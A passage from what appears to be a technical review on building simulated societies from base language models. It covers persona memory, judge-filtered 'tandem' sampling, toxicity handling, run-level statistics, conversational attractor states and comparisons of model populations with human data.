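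Luo and Laban looked for a cause in how programs store the conversation. If two agents receive the same transcript with the same chat-template labels, one sees its own past lines labelled "user", as if its partner had written them. Their fix stores each line with the speaker's real identity and relabels the history before every call, so each agent sees its own lines as "self" and the other agent's as "partner". They compared the two methods in conversations of up to 20 turns, using GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine pairings.

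With the ordinary shared transcript, human annotators found that an agent had taken over its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pairing. With relabelling, they found no such conversations. An automatic judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, so the true rate may be somewhat above zero. Luo and Laban also asked the agents the same questions about their values, feelings and motives at intervals, and measured how far the answers drifted from the first ones. Relabelling reduced this drift much less than it reduced role takeovers, with Cohen's d between −0.05 and −0.75.

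The partner also affects how stable a persona looks. Luo and Laban's larger dataset has ten conversations per persona. When GPT-4o-mini played the persona opposite another GPT-4o-mini, the conversation most similar to a given one in the collection came from the same persona 96% of the time. Opposite DeepSeek-V3.2, this fell to 50%. Some of the drop may be healthy variety, but a persona that stays consistent in a test with one partner may not do so in a simulation that mixes models.

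Abdulhai and colleagues used a program that reminded each agent of its role at every step, kept replies short and regenerated any reply in which the agent forgot its role, but the agents were still often inconsistent. They then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, with consistency as the reward, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. A researcher could in principle train a base model this way, but the reward would discourage ordinary human changes of mind, and the training might remove some of the variety that makes a base model worth using.

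### Memory for a base-model agent

None of these remedies transfers directly to base models, because a message that begins "As a reminder of your persona" would look out of place in the minutes of a council meeting. The nearest evidence for base models is Moon and colleagues' filtering, which they tested only on single decisions. The relabelling problem should hardly arise, because a transcript that names the speaker of every line already shows each agent who said what, and the event log serves the same purpose as Luo and Laban's neutral store. The other cause they propose still applies, because once one agent slips, the slip is in every agent's context and the others may copy it.

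A base-model program can repeat the persona without any message, since it assembles each agent's view afresh before every turn. It can cap the view at, say, 8,000 tokens and divide it like this:

1. The backstory, 2,500 tokens, which the program never cuts.
2. A diary in the agent's voice, 1,500 tokens, which covers everything older than the recent talk and includes the facts the agent has invented about itself.
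3. The last 65 turns or so word for word, 4,000 tokens, ending with the agent's label.

The backstory then stays at 31% of the context however long the run lasts. If the agent still drifts, the program can put the diary first and the backstory directly before the current scene, which serves the same purpose as repeating the persona. This takes more computing time, because the software can reuse its work on the start of a prompt only if it hasn't changed.

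The diary suits a base model because its training data includes diary entries. After the meeting, the program gives the model Peter's view and the opening "14 March. Council tonight." to continue. An assistant-tuned model could summarise the meeting more reliably, but a neutral summary would add several hundred words in an assistant's style to Peter's memory, where they would become an example of how he writes. A diary entry is also selective, as human memory is. Peter may leave out the point he lost and dwell on Aisha's remark about the combine.

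An entry can also include invented details. If Peter's entry mentions a vote that never took place, he will treat it as part of his past and bring it up at the next meeting. The program should compare each entry with the events Peter witnessed and have the model write a new one if it reports a public event that isn't in the log. Invented private matters, such as a phone call from his son, can stay, and the program can add them to his permanent notes.

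A base model also offers a direct way to check whether the persona still matters. For any line u that Peter speaks, with the rest of his view written as h, the program can compute

B(u) = log p(u | backstory, h) − log p(u | h)

which is how much more probable the backstory makes the line. A single line such as "Aye" will score near zero whoever says it, so the figure to watch is the average over twenty or thirty turns. If it sinks towards zero, the model would have written much the same lines for Peter without his backstory. That alone doesn't prove drift, because the diary and his recent turns may by then carry the same information. Scoring Peter's lines with Aisha's backstory in place of his own helps to separate the cases. If her life story predicts his lines as well as his does, and the two used to give different scores, the agents are probably growing alike.

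## Filtering the base model's output with an assistant-tuned model

Some of what a base model writes for Maria Dunn will be wrong in ways that no pattern search can catch. She might answer a remark that nobody made, or welcome Peter to a meeting he joined an hour ago. Assistant-tuned models write less like people than base models do, but they are good at spotting such mistakes in a transcript. Kang and colleagues propose tandem sampling, in which the base model writes several candidate replies and an assistant-tuned model, the judge, picks one without changing it.

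### How a tandem produces a turn

1. The program assembles Maria's view, ending with her label.
2. The base model continues that view N times, each time from the same starting point, and the program trims every candidate to a single turn.
3. The program gives the judge the same view, the numbered candidates and a rubric, which is a list of criteria a reply must meet.
4. The judge chooses a candidate, and the program adds it to the log.

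In symbols, with c as the context and s as the judge's score,

û = argmax s(u, c), over u in {u⁽¹⁾, …, u⁽ᴺ⁾}, each u⁽ⁱ⁾ drawn from p(u | c)

Kang and colleagues tried two variants. In User Agent, the judge first writes a plan of what the speaker believes, wants and intends, then scores the candidates and selects one. In Critique Only, the judge writes no plan. It goes through the candidates in order, marks each one pass or fail on every criterion, and takes the first that passes them all. Their tables give one tandem figure for each pair of models, so they don't show which variant works better.

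Taking the first pass distorts the output less than taking the highest score. If a(u) is the probability that the judge passes reply u, the first-pass rule with plenty of candidates returns u with probability

p(u | c) a(u) / Σ p(u′ | c) a(u′)

If the assistant-tuned model accepts or rejects each reply separately, equally acceptable replies keep the relative probabilities the base model gave them. Choosing the highest-scoring reply instead shifts the output towards the kind of reply the assistant-tuned model scores highly, and adding candidates shifts it further.

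The rubric should therefore list only faults. For Maria, these might be that the reply doesn't belong in the record of this meeting, includes lines from other speakers, contradicts something in her view, or relies on something she never witnessed. A criterion such as "engaging" or "constructive" would encourage the judge to pick the reply an assistant would have written. The judge should also see only Maria's view, because a judge that has read Peter's private notes can favour lines that happen to fit them.

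### Why the judge may not rewrite

Kang and colleagues' prompt has the judge copy its chosen reply character for character so that it doesn't put the reply into its own style. In a Reddit thread about a video game, their tandem returned a reply that kept the base model's three lowercase "i"s and a comma on the wrong side of its space. It is safer to have the judge return only the candidate's number and let the program copy the text, since a tuned model may correct a typo without being asked.

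*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa et al., 2025) describes a system for generating training data. A base model wrote items such as school maths problems and emails from three examples, and a tuned model then rewrote each item, keeping its idea and correcting its errors. The paper measured variety by the average similarity in meaning between pairs of items, where lower means more varied. For maths problems, rewriting barely changed the average similarity, from 0.313 to 0.305, compared with 0.421 for problems the tuned model wrote alone.

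The results were less consistent for ordinary prose. Rewriting by the tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B raised the similarity of emails from 0.350 to 0.406, more than half of the way to the tuned model's own 0.450. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, the score barely changed, at 0.356. For posts to internet discussion groups, Llama's rewriting lowered similarity from 0.162 to 0.134, while GPT-4o's raised it to 0.285. These scores measure meaning, not tone, so they can't show whether the rewritten emails sounded like an assistant. That may not matter for training data, but in a simulated conversation the tone is part of the result.

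Both groups found that the second model can't add variety that the first one lacks. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the base model with a tuned one in the first stage, similarity stayed at 0.42 after rewriting. When Kang and colleagues had the tuned Qwen3-14B judge its own candidates for Reddit, the replies were slightly less varied than without a judge.

### What the published tests found

The table gives Kang and colleagues' results for Mistral-Small. In the tandem, the base version of Mistral-Small is the writer and Qwen3-14B is the judge. MAUVE measures how closely a set of replies resembles the human set. The Vendi score, which ranges from 1 to 8, estimates how many different meanings the eight replies to one context contain. Each cell lists the scores for the base model, the tandem and the tuned model, in that order.

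| Conversations | MAUVE | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97, 0.93, 0.90 | 6.20, 5.44, 5.08 |
| AI chat (WildChat) | 0.97, 0.97, 0.62 | 5.98, 5.06, 5.54 |
| AI chat (LMSYS) | 0.95, 0.94, 0.70 | 6.21, 5.27, 5.34 |
| Travel planning | 0.59, 0.57, 0.49 | 6.42, 5.79, 4.85 |
| Restaurant and hotel booking | 0.67, 0.87, 0.67 | 5.07, 3.95, 3.86 |

The tandem's MAUVE is within 0.04 of the base model's on the first four collections and much higher on bookings, but the gain on bookings depends on the writer. With the base version of Qwen3-14B as the writer and the same judge, MAUVE on bookings fell from 0.71 to 0.40.

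Kang and colleagues describe the tandem's diversity as close to the base model's. That holds for wording on Reddit, where Self-BLEU was 0.024 for the tandem, 0.015 for the base model and 0.079 for the tuned one. But the tandem lost about two thirds of the base model's advantage in diversity of meaning on Reddit, and its replies on both AI-chat collections were less varied in meaning than the tuned model's. Mistral-Small is also a favourable case for tuning, since the tuned Qwen3-14B scored only 3.33 when it wrote Reddit replies directly.

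The tandem improves most clearly on the order of moves, such as requesting or thanking, in the booking conversations. Kang and colleagues compared how often each three-turn sequence of moves occurs in the model's dialogues and in the human ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical. The tandem scored 0.280, and the best single model, the tuned Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.310. The Mistral-Small base model scored 0.330, its tuned version 0.346, and Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it replies, 0.389. Only one turn in each sequence came from a model and the rest came from the real dialogue, so the test shows that the tandem's reply fits into a human conversation, but not that two tandems talking to each other would produce human-like sequences.

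### What it costs

Suppose that 60% of candidates pass the rubric. This is far below the 98% of turns that stayed in genre in the earlier example, because the rubric also covers sense and character. With eight candidates, the chance that all of them fail is

0.4⁸ ≈ 0.0007

and the chance that a run of 500 turns never meets such a failure is

(1 − 0.4⁸)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.72

With twelve candidates it rises to 99%. At 60 tokens a turn, one candidate takes 30,000 output tokens over the run, and eight take 240,000. Before each turn, the judge also has to read an 8,000-token view, for a total of 4 million tokens over the run, and write its critique.

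Under the first-pass rule, the program can save tokens by generating one candidate, having the judge mark it, and generating another only if it fails. This averages about 1.7 candidates per turn, or 50,000 tokens over the run. The judge has to be called more often, but the software can reuse the judge's computation on the unchanged view. The judge also can't compare candidates, which is a small loss if the rubric only lists faults.

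The figure of 0.0007 assumes that candidates fail independently, but they all continue the same context, so a bad turn from Peter can spoil most of Maria's candidates at once. Suppose that 5% of contexts are damaged in this way and only 5% of candidates pass there, while 63% pass everywhere else. The overall pass rate is still 60%, but the chance that all eight fail is

0.05 × 0.95⁸ + 0.95 × 0.37⁸ ≈ 0.034

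or about 17 failures in 500 turns. More candidates help little, since even twelve would all fail in 54% of the damaged contexts. The program has to repair the context, usually by removing the faulty turn and generating it again.

The program has to detect when every candidate reply has failed, so the judge should be able to answer "none", and the program should record each "none". Kang and colleagues' Critique Only prompt forbids the judge to reject all the candidates, which suits a test that needs one reply for each context. In a running simulation, the same rule would put the least bad of eight bad replies into every agent's memory, with no sign that all eight were bad.

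### Whether the judge brings the assistant back

The judge is an assistant-tuned model, so its preferences may reintroduce the politeness the base model was chosen to avoid. Suppose Aisha has just told Peter that nobody combines in March, and two of the candidate replies for Maria are "He does if it suits him. Sorry. Carry on, Peter" and "Thank you both, those are really helpful points." The first sounds more like a tired chair at nine in the evening, but a judge could still fail it because the transcript shows Maria as patient.

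Several results suggest that an assistant-tuned filter would reject realistic text. Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-4o three real items and one machine-written one, and asked it to find the low-quality item. A judge guessing at random would miss the machine-written item 75% of the time. GPT-4o missed it 74.5% of the time when the base Llama-3.1-70B wrote the emails, and 85% of the time when the tuned version did. With the tuned version, it therefore marked real people's emails as low quality more often than chance. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to real collections containing unusual items, which a judge mistakes for bad ones. *Echo-N1* (2025) also reports that leading language models had difficulty telling whether a person or a machine had written a sentence.

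Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small tuned model to write the next line of everyday conversations, with a language model's scores as the reward. The scores rose throughout training, but the average log-probability that the trained model gave to what people had really said fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when it reasoned before answering. Its replies became long, repetitive and over-accommodating, and never beat the human lines in a blind comparison. On 50 samples, the strongest judge tested, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with human raters at only 0.34 on whether a reply had the right intention and 0.35 on style.

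A tandem can only return something that the base model wrote, so it can't make any reply more than N times as probable as it was, whereas training can make a model write things that it would almost never have written before. With N = 8, the effect can still be large. If 10% of Maria's candidates are warm and the judge always prefers a warm one, she will be warm in 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, of her turns. The first-pass rule has a smaller effect. If the judge passes 90% of warm replies and 50% of blunt ones, her share of warm turns rises from 10% to 17%.

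In a long run, though, the selected turns become the context for later ones. In the worst case, the base model would ignore the backstories and exactly copy the mix of tones in the recent talk. The odds of a warm reply would then rise by a factor of 1.8 each time selected turns replaced the recent talk. With 65 turns of recent talk in view, this would happen seven times in 455 turns, and the share of warm replies would rise from 10% to 87%. A real run should drift less, because the backstories stay in view and the base model doesn't copy so exactly, but how much less is unknown. Kang and colleagues gave the tandem real human conversations and never fed its choices back to it, so their diversity scores can't show whether drift accumulates. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) uses a design that could show this. Each model in a chain receives the previous model's text, and the researchers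 measure the text's positivity, toxicity, difficulty and length at every step to find biases too small to detect in a single turn.

A few checks would reveal the problem in a particular simulation:

- Store every candidate with its verdict, and compare rejection rates by topic and by persona. If Peter's candidates fail twice as often as Maria's, either the base model writes Peter badly or the judge objects to Peter's manner. A person who reads some of the rejected lines, without knowing the verdicts, can tell which.
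- Run the same society with a random choice among the candidates that pass the mechanical checks for markup and stray speakers. If the judged runs end in agreement much more often, or grow warmer from round to round when the random ones don't, the judge is responsible. Each version needs several runs, because single runs differ by chance.
- Put real human lines among the candidates for a human transcript, and count how often the judge rejects them.
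- Watch the rejection rate over time. A falling rate looks like good news, but it can also mean that the agents have begun to write what the judge likes.

Some designs limit the problem from the start. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, which trains a simulator on a judge's ratings from 1 to 7, caps the rating at 5 so that a reply earns nothing extra for seeming more human than the real person's. Kang and colleagues are exploring a judge that accepts replies probabilistically. If Peter, a farmer, quotes highways law, the judge estimates how likely a farmer is to know it, say 10%, and accepts the line with that probability. If the judge always rejected such lines, no farmer in the simulated village would ever know any law.

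Another option is to drop the judge and train the writer on human conversation. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on the real replies raised the log-probability of those replies to −1.72. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) finds that user simulators trained from base models generally do better than those trained from assistant-tuned ones, especially in ending conversations and matching people's style. Such training needs a large set of conversations of the right kind, which a study of an imaginary village won't have.

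### Handling harmful text

Base models produce more abuse, slurs and threats than assistant-tuned models because they learn from web text that contains them and haven't had the post-training that teaches a model to avoid them. This is an advantage for some studies. A simulation of online moderation needs harmful posts, and Kang and colleagues count harmful output as part of realism there. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated a technology forum with an uncensored model, though not a base model, because standard aligned models tend towards politeness and consensus. Across 30 simulations, the opening posts were much more toxic than those on the real forum and the comments were less toxic. An overall average would partly hide these two errors, so toxicity needs to be compared with human data separately for each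 kind of post.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the judge can also filter out harmful replies or enforce a community's standards. In a study of conflict, it is better to assess fit and harm separately. The judge's rubric covers fit and doesn't mention tone, while a separate classifier records an abuse score for each chosen turn without removing any. An assistant-tuned judge may still fail hostile lines whatever the rubric says, or refuse to assess them, so it is worth testing it on real hostile comments before the run. The program can still block content that no such study needs, such as private details of real people, sexual material about children or usable instructions for weapons.

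Moderation belongs inside the simulated world. An abusive post enters the log, the agents who are present see it, and a moderator removes it some turns later, so the program can record who replied in the meantime. If the filter deleted the post first, the agents would never see it, and researchers could not study the quarrel it caused.

When real people take part, the filter has to run before they see any output. Any line it withholds from them should also be hidden from the agents, or the agents will keep reacting to an insult that the human participants never saw. People who read the logs afterwards need a warning about the content, and the raw logs need to be checked for abuse aimed at real individuals before any public release.

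## What base-model populations do compared with assistant-tuned ones

Two runs of the same simulated society can end differently, because each sampled line changes what the next speaker responds to. With the same model, backstories and opening lines, the Mill Lane meeting might reach a compromise in one run and end in a shouting match in another. Comparing base-model populations with assistant-tuned ones therefore means comparing how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

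### Counting runs instead of messages

Suppose a researcher holds the meeting 20 times on a base model and 20 times on its assistant-tuned version. It breaks up in 10 of the base-model runs and 2 of the others, so the difference between the two shares is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The standard error, which estimates how much this difference would vary from one such experiment to another, is

√(0.5 × 0.5/20 + 0.1 × 0.9/20) ≈ 0.13

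Two standard errors on either side of the estimate give a range of about 0.14 to 0.66. Longer meetings don't narrow this range, because even with 500 messages in each run, the researcher has 10,000 messages from each model but still only 20 meetings that either broke up or didn't.

The mistake is easier to make when the measure applies to each message, such as whether it is hostile. If half of the base model's messages and a tenth of the tuned model's are hostile, the same formula with 10,000 in place of 20 gives a standard error of 0.006, about 22 times smaller. That would be right only if messages in the same meeting had nothing to do with one another. If ρ is the correlation between two messages from the same run, and each run has m messages, then N messages carry about as much information as

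N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 messages are worth 196. The simplest safe practice is to reduce each run to one number, such as its share of hostile messages, and compare the two sets of 20 numbers.

Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between breakdown rates of 50% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 90 runs of each model.

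Few simulation studies come near this, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) does. It reports 9,115 runs of 12 open models in five economic and social games. In the repeated games, each model played 30 runs of the standard version and 10 of each variation. Variations on the one-shot games had only two runs of 50 games each, too few for a statistical test, so Bin Tareaf reports those results as descriptive.

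### The missing comparison

A direct test would run the same society many times on a base model and many times on its assistant-tuned version, changing nothing else. No published experiment appears to have done this for a free-running society. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research on simulated users evaluates instruction-tuned models, because people normally reach language models through a chat interface. It cites some evidence that base models show less sameness, flattery and persona instability, and adds that they remain sensitive to prompt wording.

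The base-model results described earlier come from single replies and single decisions. Moon and colleagues' simulated Democrats and Republicans, for example, never interacted. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' networks ran freely, but most of their agents were models trained further on social-media posts, so they were neither plain base models nor ordinary assistants. The remaining evidence is indirect. In some experiments, researchers let copies of a model talk to each other and record how the conversation develops. In others, they compare populations of tuned agents with people.

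### How conversations between copies settle

When two copies of a model talk for long enough, their conversation often settles into a characteristic pattern, however it began. Researchers call this an attractor state, after the states that a physical system returns to from many starting points.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of assistant-tuned models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. In self-play, two copies of the same model argued opposite sides. They converted each message into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for its topic. The conversations started close together in the resulting space and separated by model as they went on. The pattern persisted when both speakers were neutral "discussants", and repeated runs of selected pairings ended in similar places.

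Because they subtracted each topic's average beforehand, the result doesn't show that the model matters more than the topic. It shows that once the topic's effect is gone, the model accounts for much of what is left. Their numerical measure of separation is weaker than it looks. For model A it is

S(A) = min d²(A, B) / W(A)

where W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final messages from their own centre, d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final messages and B's, and the minimum runs over all other models. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as separation, and every model exceeds 1. But d²(A, B) always equals W(A) + W(B) plus the squared distance between the two centres, so S can never fall below 1. Two models with identical sets of final messages would score 2, and four of the eight models they score fall below that, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 1.84 for Claude Opus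 4.5. The better evidence is the repeated runs and the differences in style. An automatic judge rated Claude Haiku 4.5's tendency to comment on the conversation itself at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the next highest model at 0.12.

When different models were paired, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer to each other than the same models' self-play messages, across 17 pairs. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's self-play style, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. If a researcher puts two tuned models in one village, all the agents may end up writing more like one of the models.

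One theory is that long conversations between copies of a tuned model settle like this because they drift so far from anything in post-training that the model goes back to behaving like a base model, which tends to repeat whatever is in its context. If so, a society of base models would tend to repeat itself from the start.

A researcher tested this informally in February 2026 on the Allen Institute's Olmo models, which come with checkpoints saved throughout post-training. Two copies of the same checkpoint talked for 30 turns from each of five open-ended prompts, such as an invitation to discuss anything. The results by stage were:

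| Stage of post-training | What the conversations became |
|---|---|
| Early supervised fine-tuning | Loops of short phrases, including safety-policy bullet points with growing chains of postscripts |
| Later supervised fine-tuning (step 6,000) | Two paragraphs alternating word for word, from all five prompts |
| Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers | Varied content and no clear attractor |
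| Early reinforcement learning | The richest content, including physics, gene editing and deep-sea animals |
| Late reinforcement learning (step 2,300) | Calm, meditative text from four of the five prompts |
| Final models | Varied topics, with some long exchanges of goodbyes |

Repetition faded as post-training went on, which fits the theory that the loops are a remnant of the base model. The meditative text doesn't fit that theory, because it appeared late, after a stage with varied conversation. At least some attractors in tuned models therefore seem to come from post-training itself. The experiment can't show for certain where the attractors come from, because none of the checkpoints was the base model. Every checkpoint was also given the line "You are a helpful assistant", which frames the model as an assistant rather than a villager.

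The Olmo runs also show how much chance affects the results. Someone else compressed the saved conversations with ordinary file-compression software, which shrinks repetitive text more. Four batches from one checkpoint, after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, shrank by factors of 17, 24, 43 and 54. Some of that spread may come from changes in the set-up between batches, but the first batch alone and the last batch alone would have led to opposite conclusions about how badly that checkpoint loops.

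The content of some attractors, notably talk of consciousness and spirituality, raises a separate question about the assistant persona.

### Populations of assistant-tuned agents

Emergence AI, a company that builds software agents, ran the longest of these studies, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which simulated five towns in parallel for 15 days. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed them. All the towns had the same roles, such as engineer, conflict mediator and community anchor. Agents kept diaries and records of their relationships, read live news and weather, and voted at the town hall on proposals, which needed 70% approval to pass. Agents that failed to maintain their resources gradually lost abilities.

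The towns had visibly diverged within a week, and their outcomes ranged from stable government by deliberation to the collapse of the whole population. Akkil and colleagues also report that the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in a town of its own copies.

The study ran each condition only once, so it can't separate the effect of the model from luck. If every town had a 20% chance of collapsing regardless of its model, at least one of the five would collapse 67% of the time. Describing how Grok towns or Claude towns generally behave would take perhaps 20 towns of each kind. Each town runs continuously for 15 days, so few groups could pay for that many. A simpler world that runs in an hour would give better evidence about the models.

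In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network 214 times, with 20 to 40 agents powered by two, three or four different models. They rotated which model played which persona. They use "base model" to mean whichever model powers an agent, and all five of their models are post-trained. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received the most comments per agent in 94% of the two-model and three-model runs that included it. The choice of model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post in the two-model runs and 31.7% in the four-model runs, while the persona explained 8.6% and 5.6%.

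Part of that rise probably occurred because the four-way runs left out a model that attracted about average attention and kept the most and least popular ones. Even so, differences between tuned agents may come more from the models behind them than from their short profiles. If base models played some villagers and tuned models played the rest, it would be hard to separate the villagers' characters from the models' habits.

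#### Agents on a forum and people on a forum

Moltbook, a public forum that opened in January 2026, copies Reddit's layout, but its members are AI agents that people register and configure. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compares, over the same two weeks, five communities that exist on both sites, on consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and personal confessions. One of its measures is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all authors write equally often and approaches 1 when one author writes everything.

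| Measure | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of activity | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Share of all text items by the most active 1% | 13.5% | 47.7% |
| Posts and comments per author | 2.3 | 14.8 |
| Most items by one author | 216 | 4,219 |
| Authors active in more than one of the five communities | 0.5% | 33.8% |

These figures provide little evidence about language models themselves. People configure Moltbook agents, which check the site on a schedule, so a few agents left running at full speed could produce most of the inequality. Goyal and colleagues couldn't tell autonomous agents from ones that people were steering, and they didn't know which models the agents used. In a designed simulation, the program that chooses the next speaker would determine the participation gap, whichever kind of model writes the lines.

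The differences in wording are more informative about the models. In posts, words for negative emotion were 64% rarer on Moltbook than on Reddit, and words for anger were 77% rarer. Comments on Moltbook contained 34% fewer tentative words such as "maybe". The gap was widest in the confessions community, where people often write about what upsets them. These differences fit the evidence on single replies from assistant-tuned models, and here they appear in open conversation among thousands of agents. But individual agents were easier to tell apart by their writing than individual people were, largely because a few prolific agents had extreme styles.

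#### Matching the average without matching the people

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with hundreds of people who played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network in an earlier experiment. A player who cooperated with a cooperator earned 7 units, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10, and everyone else earned nothing. The researchers tested nine open models in the same positions with the same payoffs and kept Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to the human players'.

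The table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, followed by the standard deviation between players. In the lattice, everyone had four neighbours, while in the mixed network the number ranged from 2 to 16. In the "changing" versions, the connections changed every round.

| Network | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368, SD 0.170 | 0.291, SD 0.069 |
| Mixed | 0.405, SD 0.158 | 0.314, SD 0.148 |
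| Lattice, changing | 0.292, SD 0.209 | 0.238, SD 0.047 |
| Mixed, changing | 0.322, SD 0.209 | 0.361, SD 0.089 |

The agents' cooperation declined early and then levelled off, as people's did, but calling the totals a match would be generous, since the agents cooperated noticeably less in three of the four settings. The researchers had also chosen the model for its closeness to the human average. The larger failure is in the differences between players. Suppose that a game lasts 50 rounds and that every agent on the lattice has exactly the same 0.291 chance of cooperating each time. Luck alone would then produce a standard deviation of

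√(0.291 × 0.709/50) ≈ 0.064

which is almost the 0.069 they observed. The simulated lattice behaved nearly like one person in 625 places. Random temperatures and three alternative personas didn't change the picture, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, also produced too little variation.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then made a fifth of the agents choose at random. Some measures of timing improved, but the agents still responded to their neighbours differently from humans. Random choice doesn't give agents individuality. A human defector has a stable tendency to defect, which an agent choosing at random lacks.

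### What a base-model population would probably do

The following expectations are inferences from single replies, from models' training and from the tuned populations above. Nobody has tested them on groups.

Base models write more varied replies than assistant-tuned models and predict divided opinion better, so their agents should differ more from one another. But as the experiment with random agents shows, if the extra variety comes only from sampling, each agent's behavior will vary randomly from turn to turn. The agents will then differ in any one round but look alike over fifty. Agents need something persistent in their context to stay different, which is the main argument for giving every base-model agent a long backstory.

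Quarrels should start more often and last longer among base models than among tuned ones. Base models keep the hostile and selfish characters that post-training weakens, and they predict retaliation in repeated games better than tuned models do. In a running society, a rude line also stays in the transcript and makes a rude answer more likely. Tuned models often, but not always, move away from conflict. In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften towards neutrality whichever side they had to argue, but Grok 4.1 held a strong position throughout.

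**Less consensus.** Bin Tareaf's naming game suggests how copies of a model come to agree. Two of 24 agents meet at random and each proposes one of ten names. A convention exists once 95% of the last 50 meetings have produced a match. Agents usually reached a convention with little sign of negotiation, because they all saw the names in the same order and copies of a model tend to favour the same name. When each agent had its own shuffled list, the agents had to negotiate. Agreement then took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth.

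The chance that two copies choose the same name without communicating is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ pₖ². A hypothetical model that puts 0.7 on one name and splits the rest evenly among nine others matches itself 50% of the time. One that puts 0.28 on one name and 0.08 on each of the others matches itself 14% of the time. Tuning tends to concentrate probability on one answer, so a base-model population should start further from agreement. In the human experiments used as the benchmark, people always formed a convention, so slower consensus isn't automatically more realistic.

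A base-model society will produce more stray text, contradictions and loops than an assistant-tuned one. Repetition also works against the variety and disagreement predicted above. If ten agents copy the phrasing of the last sixty turns, they may come to sound alike even while their opinions differ. A careful study would measure the spread of opinions and of wording separately, because one could rise while the other falls.

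Two of the findings above make all four expectations uncertain. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, in which each of four players decides how much to put into a shared pot, the first-round contributions of 8 of 11 models were statistically equivalent to people's. After ten rounds of responding to one another, no model matched the human result, so a match in the first round is weak evidence of a match in the tenth. On the lattice, Llama 4's average was passably close to that of a human crowd, but its agents showed almost none of the variety found among people. A realistic average therefore gives little reason to think the individual agents are realistic.

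### When the prompt changes the population

Researchers often use simulations to answer "what if" questions, such as whether villagers would accept the closure of Mill Lane more readily if the council offered a residents' permit. They simulate the village meeting with and without the offer and compare the outcomes. In an experiment on people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference comes from the offer. Lin and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for simulated people, because a language model infers who is speaking from everything in its context, including the treatment.

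Let L be what the prompt says about Peter, A the treatment, X everything about him that the prompt leaves open, and Y his response. A proper experiment averages over a fixed population of possible Peters, P(X | L), but a language model averages over P(X | A, L), the Peters who would plausibly be in a meeting where this offer is made. If the two distributions differ, changing the offer also changes which Peters are simulated, so a change in Y may not be due to the offer alone.

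An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose half of the farmers who fit Peter's description need the lane for their machinery, and 90% of these oppose closing it. The other half don't need it, and 30% of them oppose it. Opposition is then 60%. Suppose further that the offer changes no one's mind, but that talk of permits makes the model infer a Peter who drives down the lane every day, so that 80% of the simulated Peters need it. Opposition rises to

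0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

and the researcher reports that offering permits makes farmers 18 points more hostile.

Lin and colleagues tested whether a treatment changes a simulated person's background by asking questions whose answers it couldn't have changed in a real person. In one experiment, simulated respondents defined only by age and sex read a leading statement before a political survey question, then stated their race, citizenship and party. The answers differed with the statement in every family of models they tried, though by very different amounts in their conversation experiments. To reduce this drift, they had the simulated people answer further questions about themselves under both treatments, chose one of the answers at random, wrote it into the persona for both, and repeated the process. This usually worked, though generic details such as region, income and marital status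 sometimes made the drift worse at first. Questions close to the topic of the experiment helped most.

These tests used single simulated users. A society probably makes the problem harder, because the treatment also changes what the others say, and their lines affect who Peter seems to be. Base models could be more prone to this, because the character they simulate depends more on context than an assistant-tuned model's does. Transcript prompts rely on the same dependence, so a researcher can't simply remove it.

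The check is easy to add to the simulation loop. After each run, the program asks a temporary copy of Peter an interviewer's question, such as how many acres he farms or how he voted at the last election. The answers should have roughly the same distribution with and without the offer. With 20 runs in each condition and a yes-or-no question that splits evenly, chance produces an average gap of about 0.13 between the two proportions of yes answers. If the gap is clearly larger, the detail that keeps shifting should go in the backstory, in the same words for both conditions.

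The objection also applies to comparisons between base and tuned models. A transcript prompt for the base model and a chat-style prompt for the tuned model describe slightly different people, so the prompts could cause a difference between the societies. Running both models with both prompts shows how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

### Validity criteria and the experiment still to run

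Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, propose six conditions that any simulation of collective behaviour should meet. They reviewed 41 studies, set aside nine whose code wasn't public, and judged that only 4 of the other 32 met all six. The right-hand column applies each condition to base models.

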